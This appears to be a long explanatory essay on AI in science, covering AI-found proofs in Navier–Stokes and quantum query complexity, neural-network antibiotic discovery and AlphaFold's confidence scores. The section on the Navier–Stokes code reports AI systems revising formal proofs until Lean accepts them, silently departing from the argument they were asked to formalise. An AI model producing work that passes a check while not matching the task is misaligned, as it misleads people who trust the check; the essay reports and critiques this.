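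OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a blow-up in which a fluid's speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. A smooth force pushes the fluid, which starts at rest, and it forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching as it shrinks and speeds up. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

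The hard part is keeping the force f smooth. It is easy to choose a velocity that becomes infinite and solve the equation for f, but f will usually become infinite too, which amounts to pushing the fluid infinitely hard. In OpenAI's vortex, the equation's other terms become infinite, but they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

A toy equation for a single speed v shows how a gentle push can have such an effect:

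dv/dt = v² − v + f

If v starts at 0 and there is no force, v stays at 0. A constant push of f = 1 makes v infinite after about 2.4 units of time, because the v² term makes v grow faster as v increases and outgrows the friction term −v. In the real equations, (u·∇)u acts a little like v², and the question was whether its effect could ever outgrow that of viscosity.

The strategy came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa built blow-ups from an infinite cascade of layers, each of them a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. When they added up the layers, the total force was no longer smooth, so their results fell short of what the Clay problem demands. OpenAI's agents found a cascade that avoids this. (Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had announced a related result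 with Alpöge hours earlier, disputes OpenAI's account of how it came to use the strategy.)

### Solved as written

The official description of the Clay problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats at regular intervals. Under statements C and D, some smooth starting motion and some smooth force lead to a breakdown in each of those settings. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D.

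A and C could both be true, if fluids can blow up when a force acts on them but never on their own. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave the force out when they state the problem, because they assumed it made no difference. They may feel that OpenAI has solved the problem as written but not the one they had in mind, and it is unclear whether the method can be extended to a fluid without a force. The force in the proof has to keep acting until the blow-up. If it stopped earlier, the fluid at that moment would be a smooth starting state that blows up on its own, and OpenAI would have settled the unforced question too.

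This leaves open the question many experts care about most, but I don't think it counts against the claim, since the official text plainly allows a force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that text, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### A paper that does not match its code

OpenAI posted the paper and the Lean code together. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, considered this the overlooked news, because writing formal proofs had until very recently been extremely tedious. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that in at least two places the code does not check the argument in the paper, though many readers will have assumed that it does.

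They explain the problem with an example from school algebra. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a proof of this that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to turn the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the user's own proof was wrong.

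This can happen whenever acceptance by Lean is the only test. The AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and no step checks the code against the original argument. If the original argument contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

The first mismatch in OpenAI's work concerns an operation that undoes a derivative. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses m + 5. Both versions split a function into waves whose sizes must have a finite sum. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, so the sizes shrink like 1/k³ with m + 4 derivatives and like 1/k⁴ with m + 5. In two dimensions, either rate is fast enough for a finite sum. The Lean code's weaker estimate was evidently good enough for its proof, since the kernel accepted the proof.

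The second mismatch is more substantial. At one point OpenAI has to show that two solutions of the same problem are identical, which requires a bound on an effect of the pressure. The paper and the code give different bounds and derive them differently. The paper cites a theorem from the literature that the code avoids by using an easier fact and an extra derivative.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs ordinary peer review because the code does not establish that it is correct. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee faithful translation of mathematical text in general, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Because this result covers all possible texts, it is little guide to whether one particular paper can be translated faithfully. They found their own examples through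 careful reading and with help from ChatGPT.

OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Anders Hansen himself thinks that the code does solve the problem. The reply reasonably defends the theorem, and OpenAI had described the code only as formalising the paper's "results". But few people will read the code containing the argument that Lean checked, and the paper's own argument still needs a referee. Mathematicians who want to use one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere can't assume that a computer has verified it.

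Better tools might help readers compare the formal proof with a detailed written one. *Unit* (2026) presents a proof checker that reports which definitions each step relies on. The paper concedes that even matching reports wouldn't establish that the two arguments are the same.

### A limit on quantum speed-ups

The second proof is about how much a quantum computer can gain when it has to look up its input one piece at a time, with each look-up counted as a query. The algorithm behind Peter Shor's method for factoring numbers needs exponentially fewer queries than any classical algorithm, but it only works on inputs that repeat with some period, and hardly any inputs do. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis thought that large speed-ups always need special structure like this. They expected that, on most inputs, a classical algorithm could estimate the quantum algorithm's chance of answering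 "yes" with only polynomially more queries.

They reduced this to a conjecture about polynomials. Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n bits whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in p when somebody flips it. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture holds that if p varies a good deal and has low degree, at least one bit has a large influence. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, gives an explicit version:

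largest influence ≥ (Var(p) / d)⁷

where Var(p) is the variance of p over random inputs. The degree matters because of cases like a majority vote. With 101 voters the result varies as much as it can, yet each voter has an influence of only about 0.08, and the figure keeps falling as the electorate grows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the polynomial for a vote among 101 people has degree 101.

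The chance that a quantum algorithm with T queries answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. A classical algorithm can read the most influential bit, fix its value and repeat with the remaining polynomial until that polynomial is nearly constant. Turturean shows that (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ queries are enough for an error of at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. For 10 quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 6.6 × 10³⁴ classical queries. The theorem therefore rules out exponential growth in the number of classical queries, but it doesn't give a practical method. It also doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, because the inputs that algorithm needs are so rare.

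David Turturean, a researcher at PSI, chose the problem and built the system around an unreleased Anthropic model, which produced the mathematics. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reported that the model found a complete proof on the third day and then improved it twice.

Lean checked the main theorem and its restatement in Aaronson and Ambainis's original terms. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matches what the two men meant, and Turturean quotes their wording in full for this purpose. The step from polynomials to quantum algorithms also rests on ordinary published proofs, the main ones from 2014 or earlier. These have had years of scrutiny, so relying on them alongside the Lean check seems sensible.

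The conjecture's history shows why the check was worth having. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof. Before studying it closely, Aaronson (2019) wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear" and involved all the concepts he had expected. Keller and Klein later withdrew the proof. In 2026 Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand Turturean's proof but considered it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. He mentioned the Lean version and that a group of leading researchers had explained the result.

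### What the explanation added

PSI had shared the proof with those researchers before announcing it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), three of them at Stanford and one at MIT, dated their exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, 10 November, four days after the announcement. They used Anthropic's public models in working through the proof. They accepted a weaker bound, with the eighth power of the variance and the twelfth of the degree, to make the ideas easier to see.

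The main idea concerns certificates, which are sets of input bits that settle the answer whatever the other bits are. In a majority vote of yes, yes and no, the first two votes are a certificate for "yes". A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight, so that any set of flips that changes the answer has a total weight of at least 1. Its size is the sum of all the weights. When all three people vote yes, an ordinary certificate needs two votes, but a fractional certificate can give each vote a weight of ½, for a size of 1.5.

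Suppose that a function answers "yes" on a fraction q of inputs and that every input has a fractional certificate costing at most K. A simple form of Turturean's new inequality is then

largest influence ≥ 4q(1 − q) / K²

For the three voters, q = ½ and K = 2, so one of them must have an influence of at least ¼. In fact, each has an influence of ½. The proof builds special pairings of inputs and uses determinants to show that they exist.

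Earlier researchers had shown that a bounded polynomial of degree d has certificates of size at most a constant times d² at every input. The remaining task is to turn p into a yes-or-no function by testing whether its value exceeds some threshold. Certificates become very large for inputs close to the threshold, so the argument needs a finer form of the inequality that averages over inputs and still holds despite a few bad ones.

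Blanc and colleagues give readers information about the proof that the kernel's acceptance of the code does not provide. They point out that the d² bound is the only step that uses the degree, so the proof also shows that any bounded function with small certificates has an influential variable. They also explain why a simpler inequality based on the worst input would not be enough, and they give a counterexample to the main conjecture in an earlier proof strategy by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang.

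Other researchers reused the inequality almost at once. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, also dated 10 November, combined a special case of it with a method of their own. Their bound for problems defined on only some inputs grows with the sixth power of the number of quantum queries. They took nothing else from Turturean's proof and reproved the special case from scratch, so their result doesn't depend on his Lean code. They may not have needed the exposition either, but they did need a written argument in which a person could find the useful part.

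### Results without a full check

Both theorems seem more secure than some of OpenAI's other claims. In October 2026 the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. The collection includes retracted papers, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Readers of those manuscripts have to find any mistakes themselves, often in a text that no human author can explain.

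Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between elementary particles. Another of the Clay problems asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part. Hindustan Times reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the committee first wanted to be convinced it was correct. OpenAI released its model's output on two other famous problems the same day. Holding back a doubtful proof is responsible, but announcing it at the same time is not, because outsiders hear a claim they cannot judge.

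### What a proof is for

Before either of these announcements, the quantum theorist Henry Yuen had described what a Lean proof leaves out. OpenAI's system had settled a question about quantum games that he had worked on as a student and left open in 2016. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that the proof was correct, partly because of its Lean version, but added, "But that doesn't give me any understanding." He expected he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but he wanted to know why anyone would have tried this approach, what else the techniques could prove and what the result implied about quantum information.

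Many mathematicians share his view of what proofs are for. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) write that a proof provides two things, certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion is true. They warn that automation could cause a permanent loss of understanding. One of the declaration's drafters wrote in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. According to a summary by The Dreamers, the mathematician Terence Tao welcomed the Navier–Stokes result but argued that a solution's lasting value comes from understanding and reusable ideas. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recommended a statement by winners of the Fields Medal,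 one of the highest honours in mathematics, to anyone puzzled by the complaint that OpenAI had solved a problem without advancing the science.

Another reader of the blog compared such proofs to the Risch algorithm, which computers use to find integrals. The algorithm gives no insight into how anyone might have found the answer, but it is enough for people who only want to calculate. Turturean made a similar point about his own theorem. He told TechCrunch, as relayed by UA.News, that a negative result lets researchers stop working on an approach that can't succeed. The blog's author observed that mathematicians were now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem first and write an understandable explanation later.

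The Aaronson–Ambainis proof supports much of this reply. Several consequences followed from the statement alone the day it was proved. Theorists often compare two kinds of computer by giving both access to the same random black box. Earlier in 2026, Blanc and his co-authors had shown that, if the conjecture held, proving a quantum advantage in that setting would also require proving one for ordinary computation with no black box, which nobody knows how to do. Like many theorems that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis, their result became unconditional without anyone having to understand the new proof.

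But extracting the certificate inequality required understanding part of the argument. The exposition also answers much of what Yuen asked. It traces the approach to work that Lovett and Zhang published in 2023, and the inequality already has a second use.

The Navier–Stokes result makes it harder to argue that settling a question is enough. Quanta Magazine notes that it has no immediate practical consequences, since real fluids consist of molecules and can't flow infinitely fast. It saves researchers from trying to prove that smoothly forced fluids always stay smooth, but most of them wanted to know about fluids without a force, which the theorem doesn't cover. A clear account of why the cancellation works and what the force contributes might suggest an answer. Mathematicians understand the general strategy, thanks to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the proof is less mysterious than the Riemann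 code was when it appeared. But Hindustan Times reported that they were still trying to follow its details at the end of October, and the mismatches with the Lean code probably made this harder.

In one case, an explanation followed a formal proof within days, because PSI consulted experts before the announcement and four of them were willing to write it. Blanc and colleagues took no money from PSI or Anthropic and do not intend to publish their exposition at a conference or in a journal, so they gave up much of the usual reward. Volunteers seem unlikely to do the same for hundreds of manuscripts. The Leiden Declaration suggests that mathematical organisations could require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. This would shift the work to whoever wants credit for the theorem, which seems fairer. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to describe the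 argument that Lean actually accepted.

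## Antibiotics found by neural networks

In 2020 a group led from MIT announced halicin, an antibiotic that a neural network had picked out of a library of drug candidates. Nobody could say why the network scored it highly, but any laboratory could test it by adding it to a dish of bacteria and checking whether they grew. The network supplied only a shortlist, so halicin fits Duede's defence of opaque models better than his aftershock example.

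### From a shortlist to halicin

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) began with an ordinary screen. They put each of 2,560 samples, from a library of approved drugs and a collection of natural products, in a well with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. After 16 hours they measured how cloudy the wells were, since growing bacteria cloud the liquid. Removing duplicates left 2,335 molecules, 120 of which had stopped most of the growth. They trained a neural network on these results and the molecules' structures, without giving it any information about how antibiotics work.

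A chemist draws a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, which mathematicians call a graph. The network starts with a list of numbers for each bond, recording facts such as which elements it joins and whether it is single or double. It then updates every list five times by this rule:

h(b) ← φ(W · [h(b), Σ h(c)])

Here h(b) is the list for bond b, and the sum runs over the neighbouring bonds c. The square brackets join the two lists end to end, W is a table of trained weights and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each list reflects the bond's neighbours after one round, and the part of the molecule within about five bonds after five rounds. The network adds up all the lists, appends 200 standard chemical measurements of the whole molecule and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The team trained 20 copies of the network and averaged their scores.

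Older methods described a molecule with a "fingerprint", in which each entry recorded whether a known group of atoms was present. The entries in the network's lists don't have meanings like this, so a chemist can't tell from them why a molecule got its score.

The network reached an AUC of 0.896 on held-out molecules. But each held-out set contained only about a dozen active molecules, so the laboratory tests that followed are much better evidence. The team used the network to score the 6,111 molecules in the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of molecules that researchers had studied as treatments for human diseases, and tested the 99 highest-scoring ones that were not in the training data. They later searched two other libraries, retraining the network on the new results each time.

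| Molecules that Stokes and colleagues tested | Number tested | Active | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training screen, without the network | 2,335 | 120 | 5.1% |
| Drug Repurposing Hub, highest scores | 99 | 51 | 51.5% |
| Drug Repurposing Hub, lowest scores | 63 | 2 | 3.2% |
| Tuberculosis library, highest scores | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| ZINC15 database, high scores and unfamiliar structures | 23 | 8 | 34.8% |

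The hit rate among the top 99 was ten times that of the ordinary screen. This probably overstates the network's ability a little, because a library of drugs is likely to contain relatives of known antibiotics, which are easier to recognise. Halicin, which looked quite unlike the antibiotics in use, ranked only 89th, so the team would have missed it if they had stopped after 80 tests.

The tuberculosis library contained molecules very different from the training data. The network scored none of them above about 0.37, and none of those tested worked, so the low scores were not misleading. The team also scored 107 million of the roughly 1.5 billion molecules in ZINC15, a database for searching by computer. This took four days and covered about a hundred times more molecules than a laboratory can screen. They then chose 23 that scored above 0.8 and had little resemblance to any known antibiotic.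 If the scores had been accurate probabilities, at least 18 should have worked. Only eight did, even though the team now counted activity against any of five species. The scores overstated the success rate, apparently because of distribution shift, since the researchers had deliberately picked molecules unlike those in the training data. One in three is still a very good success rate for such molecules.

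### How halicin kills

Halicin had already been studied, under the name SU3327, as a possible diabetes drug that blocks a human enzyme. The network's score did not show how halicin killed bacteria, so the team had to find out by experiment.

The researchers first tried to breed resistant bacteria, because the mutated gene often points to the drug's target, but they had none after 30 days of exposure. They then measured which genes *E. coli* switched on and off in response to halicin. The genes for swimming quickly became less active, which earlier research had linked to a loss of voltage across the cell membrane. They hypothesized that halicin disrupts the proton motive force, the store of energy that bacteria maintain by pumping protons out through the membrane. This force consists of a difference in acidity and a difference in voltage across the membrane, and a cell that loses it dies.

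The researchers tested the hypothesis in several ways. Halicin was weaker in more alkaline surroundings, as they would expect if it destroyed the difference in acidity. Cells make up for a lost difference in acidity by raising their voltage, so the researchers also used a dye that dims when the voltage rises. The dye dimmed as soon as they added halicin, and dimmed further with more of it. Part of the explanation is still tentative, including the idea that halicin binds iron before it reaches the membrane.

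In mice, halicin cleared skin wound infections caused by a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual antibiotics. After a day, untreated wounds held about 100 million bacteria per gram, while five of the six treated mice had too few to detect. These experiments were small, and halicin did little against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another dangerous hospital bacterium. *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans*, which tested the drug in infected worms, also notes this weakness.

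Halicin's novelty is also limited. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that two existing antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, also contain a nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens. But halicin does not seem to share nitrofurantoin's weaknesses. Stokes and colleagues found that it worked just as well on *E. coli* with gene deletions that make the bacteria resistant to nitrofurantoin.

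### Searching the model for the parts that matter

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, published online by *Nature* in December 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues, including James Collins, a leader of the halicin project, measured how 39,312 compounds affected *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells. They trained graph networks on the results and scored 12,076,365 more compounds for antibiotic activity and toxicity. They then looked for the part of each promising molecule responsible for its high score, because a score alone gives a chemist little to build on.

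The method is called Monte Carlo tree search, which the game-playing program AlphaGo also used. In outline, it works like this:

1. Start with a molecule that scores highly.
2. Delete a bond or ring from its edge, and keep deleting until only a small fragment is left.
3. Give the fragment to the network. If it still scores highly, it is a candidate explanation, or "rationale".
4. Go back to the whole molecule and delete in a different order, favouring the choices that have led to high-scoring fragments so far.

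The last step matters because there are far too many orders of deletion to try them all. Molecules that share a rationale then form a possible structural class. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found one class that works against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. It reduced MRSA infections in mice.

Active compounds turned up more often in the classes built on rationales, so the explanations seem to have improved the yield. This is probably because a score that depends on one compact piece of a molecule is more reliable than one that depends on a chance feature of the whole molecule. The explanations can't have added new facts about bacteria, because the search only queries the network. The benefit for reuse is clearer, because a chemist who knows which piece to keep can vary the rest to make the drug safer or easier to produce, and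 can look for the same piece in other molecules.

A rationale can faithfully show what the network relied on without explaining how the drug works. Wong and colleagues still needed laboratory experiments to find that their compounds disturb the proton motive force, as halicin does. A fragment's score may also be unreliable, because fragments are often unlike anything in the training data.

### Designed molecules, and a predicted target

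Halicin and the compounds Wong found came from existing lists, but Collins's group has since used generative models to propose new molecules. eWeek's *MIT's Antibiotics Breakthrough* reported in August 2025 that two of them, NG1 for drug-resistant gonorrhoea and DN1 for MRSA, had cleared infections in mice. Both appear to damage the bacterial membrane, and NG1 also acts on a protein that no earlier antibiotic had targeted.

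The designed molecules were hard to make. *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* (Nature, 2026) reports that the group's models produced several million designs, which filters reduced to 90 that seemed feasible. The researchers eventually found a company that could make 22 of them. Six worked, a hit rate of 27 percent among the molecules that could be made. Jonathan Stokes of McMaster University, who had led the halicin work, has tried to avoid the problem with SyntheMol-RL, a program that designs molecules using only available building blocks and known reactions. Peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, are easier to make. César de la Fuente's group at the University of Pennsylvania has made and tested about 100 designed peptides, and about 86 percent worked against at least one bacterium.

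In 2025, Catacutan, Tran and colleagues found the antibiotic enterololin by ordinary screening, then used AI to find out how it works (*Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*). They tested 10,747 compounds on a strain of *E. coli* that affects people with inflammatory bowel disease. Enterololin acts on that bacterium and its relatives, and it largely spared the other gut bacteria of infected mice. The team used DiffDock, a model from Regina Barzilay's laboratory at MIT that predicts how small molecules bind to proteins. DiffDock predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps move fatty proteins towards the cell's outer membrane.

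The team then tried again to breed resistant bacteria and succeeded. Most of the mutations were in *lolC* and *lolE*, two of the genes for that group. This is strong confirmation, because the researchers did not choose where the mutations would occur. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* reports that the whole investigation took about six months, compared with the usual 18 months to two years.

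McMaster University's *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* makes two claims that need some qualification: that enterololin is brand-new, and that the AI prediction was, to the researchers' knowledge, a global first. According to *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, a 2026 review, chemists already knew the molecule as an inhibitor of the human enzyme Bub1. The review adds that Stokes's group turned to enterololin after finding abaucin, another antibiotic, while looking for more drugs that act on the same transport system. The group therefore had reason to take DiffDock's prediction seriously. One correct prediction is also little evidence of how often the tool is right. Stokes told ContagionLive (2025) that researchers can't assume such models are correct, and that the prediction was useful because it guided what his team tested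 next.

### How far they have got in people

None of these molecules has become a medicine. Six years after its discovery, halicin has succeeded only in the laboratory. Nature reported that antibiotics found with AI were all still in preclinical development, before any human trial, and quoted Barzilay as saying "we still don't really have a new antibiotic". Stokes's company has licensed enterololin, and in 2025 he and his colleagues hoped to begin trials within three years.

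In October 2026 the company Radical Numerics said that doctors had treated a patient with viruses designed by its AI model. TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026) describes them as bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria, with a redesigned part that grips the bacterium. The patient's *E. coli* infection had resisted antibiotics and every available natural phage. US regulators allowed the treatment under compassionate use, which is for seriously ill patients with no good alternative.

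The company says the viruses eliminated the patient's bacteria in a dish, but it has not disclosed what happened to the patient. Even if the patient recovered, a single case has no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the treatment helped. The microbiologist Brandon Berryhill warned in IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?* that laboratory results don't reliably predict how such viruses behave in a human infection.

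### Why medicine accepts an unknown mechanism

In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Semafor technology editor Reed Albergotti (2026) predicts that explanation will matter less and less, and that new drugs will come from finding patterns in huge data sets and from automated trial and error. Such drugs could be approved in the US without an explanation of how they work. Since 1962, US law has required evidence that a drug is safe and substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it works. If the mechanism is unknown, the manufacturer has to state this in the prescribing information, as the makers of Zittrain's example, modafinil, did.

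This is reasonable because a randomised trial measures a drug's effect directly. Suppose researchers divide 800 patients at random into two equal groups. In the group given the new drug, 80 percent recover, compared with 70 percent in the group given the old one. Because the patients were assigned at random, the groups can differ at the start only by luck, whether in age, genes or something nobody has thought of. If the drugs were equally good, a gap this large would arise by luck only about once in a thousand trials. This calculation doesn't depend on how the drug works or on whether a person or a neural network suggested it.

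A convincing mechanism can't replace a clinical trial. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress the irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. The drugs suppressed these irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

Trials may miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people still has a 5 percent chance of including no such injury. Antibiotics also have a problem that most drugs do not. Bacteria change, so the strains in circulation ten years after a trial may respond differently to the drug.

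### What a known mechanism adds

Knowing how an antibiotic works helps most with resistance. Catacutan and colleagues found that between one in 100 million and one in 10 million bacteria became resistant to enterololin. An infection of a billion bacteria would therefore contain 10 to 100 resistant cells before the first dose. Because the researchers know where most of the mutations occur, a hospital could look for them in a patient's bacteria and notice early if they began to spread. The team that tested halicin spread about a billion *E. coli* on plates and found no resistant colonies after a week. This may be because halicin disrupts the proton motive force, which a cell can't easily do without, whereas a small change in a single protein can be enough to keep a drug from binding to it.

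An explanation also lets doctors predict interactions they have not tested. Bacteria take up tetracycline using the difference in acidity, which halicin destroys. They take up kanamycin mainly using the difference in voltage, which rises in response. So halicin should weaken tetracycline and strengthen kanamycin, and Stokes and colleagues found that it does both. The same reasoning applies to other antibiotics that enter by either route. This at least partly answers Zittrain's worry about the number of drug combinations that would otherwise need testing.

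The benefit for toxicity is less certain. Human cells also keep a proton gradient, in their mitochondria, so halicin's developers know to check for damage there. Bub1, the human enzyme that enterololin inhibits, helps cells to divide, so tissues that renew themselves quickly deserve particular attention. The 2026 review gives 16 micrograms per millilitre as the dose of enterololin that stops a patient's strain of *E. coli*, and Catacutan and colleagues report substantial harm to human cells at about 100, which is a narrow margin for the drug on its own. In mice they combined it with SPR741, which makes the bacterial outer membrane easier to get through.

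But knowing how a drug kills bacteria may not help predict its side effects. Trovafloxacin belonged to a family of antibiotics known to block the enzymes that bacteria need to copy their DNA. US regulators approved it in 1997 and restricted it in 1999 after reports of liver failure, which nobody had reason to expect from how the drug killed bacteria.

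## AlphaFold's protein structures and its confidence scores

Determining the structure of a single protein by experiment can take months or years. The neural network AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million structures, far more than anyone could check this way. Biologists who use these predictions rely on confidence scores, in which the model estimates its own errors. Duede counted predicted protein structures among the cases where opacity is a problem, so it matters how far these scores can replace experiments.

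### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do and which drugs can bind to it. Reading a protein's sequence from DNA is easier than measuring its shape. In 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues) described DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and reported that experimenters had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

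AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, the structures of a few relatives. It gives out a position for every atom except the hydrogens. The alignment helps because residues that touch tend to evolve together. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may keep working only if its neighbour becomes smaller. Positions that vary together across many species are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart on the chain. The network works roughly like this:

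1. It keeps one table for the alignment and another with an entry for every pair of residues, and uses each to update the other 48 times.
2. Some of the updates look at three residues at once, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 10 from C.
3. A second part of the network starts with all the residues at a single point, then moves and rotates them into a structure.
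4. The network takes its own result back in as an input and repeats the process.

AlphaFold's method is not a theory of how proteins fold. The network often breaks the chain while moving the residues, which a real protein could not do, so its intermediate structures don't show how a protein reaches its final shape. AlphaFold explicitly calculates physical forces only at the end, to correct impossible bonds, and this doesn't make the prediction more accurate. Jumper and colleagues trained the network to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures. It can therefore arrange a pocket correctly around a zinc ion without representing the ion. In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), Beisbart argues that a correct prediction gives scientists an explanation only if they know that the network contains one and can work with it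 themselves. AlphaFold's users seldom meet both conditions.

### The blind test of 2020

Since 1994 the organisers of CASP, a contest held every two years, have given entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* (2022) reports that progress was slow until 2016 and that the structures of difficult proteins remained too hard to predict. AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth round, CASP14, in 2020.

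To measure the error, one lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and compares the central carbon atom of each residue:

r.m.s.d. = √( (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|² )

AlphaFold's error is measured by comparing the predicted and measured positions of a protein's atoms. Across 87 domains, which are parts of proteins that fold independently, its median error was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. These figures leave out the worst 5 percent of residues in each domain, some of which may be real mistakes. On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 Å, measured over whole chains rather than domains. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024 (*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, 2025).

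### What the two scores estimate

A good median is little help to a biologist with one protein, who needs to know which parts of that prediction to believe. AlphaFold's first score, pLDDT, addresses this residue by residue. It is a prediction of another number, the lDDT, which anyone can calculate once the true structure is known. The calculation takes the distances from one residue to its neighbours, usually those within 15 Å, and asks how many of them the prediction got right:

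lDDT = 100 × ¼ (f₀.₅ + f₁ + f₂ + f₄)

Each f is the fraction of distances that are correct to within a given number of ångströms. Suppose a residue has four neighbours and the predicted distances are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 3 Å. The fractions within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å are ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Their average is 0.625, so the residue scores 62.5 out of 100.

For a new protein nobody can calculate this, so a small extra network estimates it. In training, software compared these estimates with the lDDT that AlphaFold's predictions actually achieved on known structures. A score is calibrated if the residues that receive a given value turn out to deserve it on average. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, tested this on 2.76 million residues from structures outside the training data. Their fitted line was

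lDDT ≈ 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

so residues with a pLDDT of 90 had a true lDDT of about 89 on average. That is excellent calibration. But the correlation was 0.73, which means that pLDDT accounted for only about half of the variation between residues. Many individual residues were much better or worse than their scores.

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues treat a pLDDT score above 70 as a sign that the backbone, the main line of the protein chain, is generally correct. Above 90, they also expect most side chains, the groups that stick out from the backbone, to point the right way. In their predictions for nearly all human proteins, 58 percent of residues scored above 70 and 36 percent scored above 90. Structures determined by experiment had covered 17 percent of residues.

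The second score, the predicted aligned error (PAE), estimates how many ångströms off residue x would be if one lined up the predicted and true structures at residue y. AlphaFold learned this from known structures too. The developers checked it mainly through pTM, which summarizes these pairwise errors to estimate how well the whole chain's predicted shape matches the true one. Over 10,795 chains, pTM had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual match.

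### A confident domain beside an uncertain linker

Suppose AlphaFold returns a protein of 280 residues with these scores:

| Part of the protein | Residues | Typical pLDDT |
|---|---|---|
| First domain | 1–120 | 93 |
| Linker | 121–150 | 40 |
| Second domain | 151–280 | 91 |

The predicted aligned error is about 2 Å between residues in the same domain and about 25 Å between residues in different domains. On the screen, the linker looks like a definite loop that holds the two domains side by side. A biologist should believe the shape of each domain but ignore the loop and the arrangement of the domains. If the domains appear to form a pocket between them, a biologist has no reason to look for a drug that fits it.

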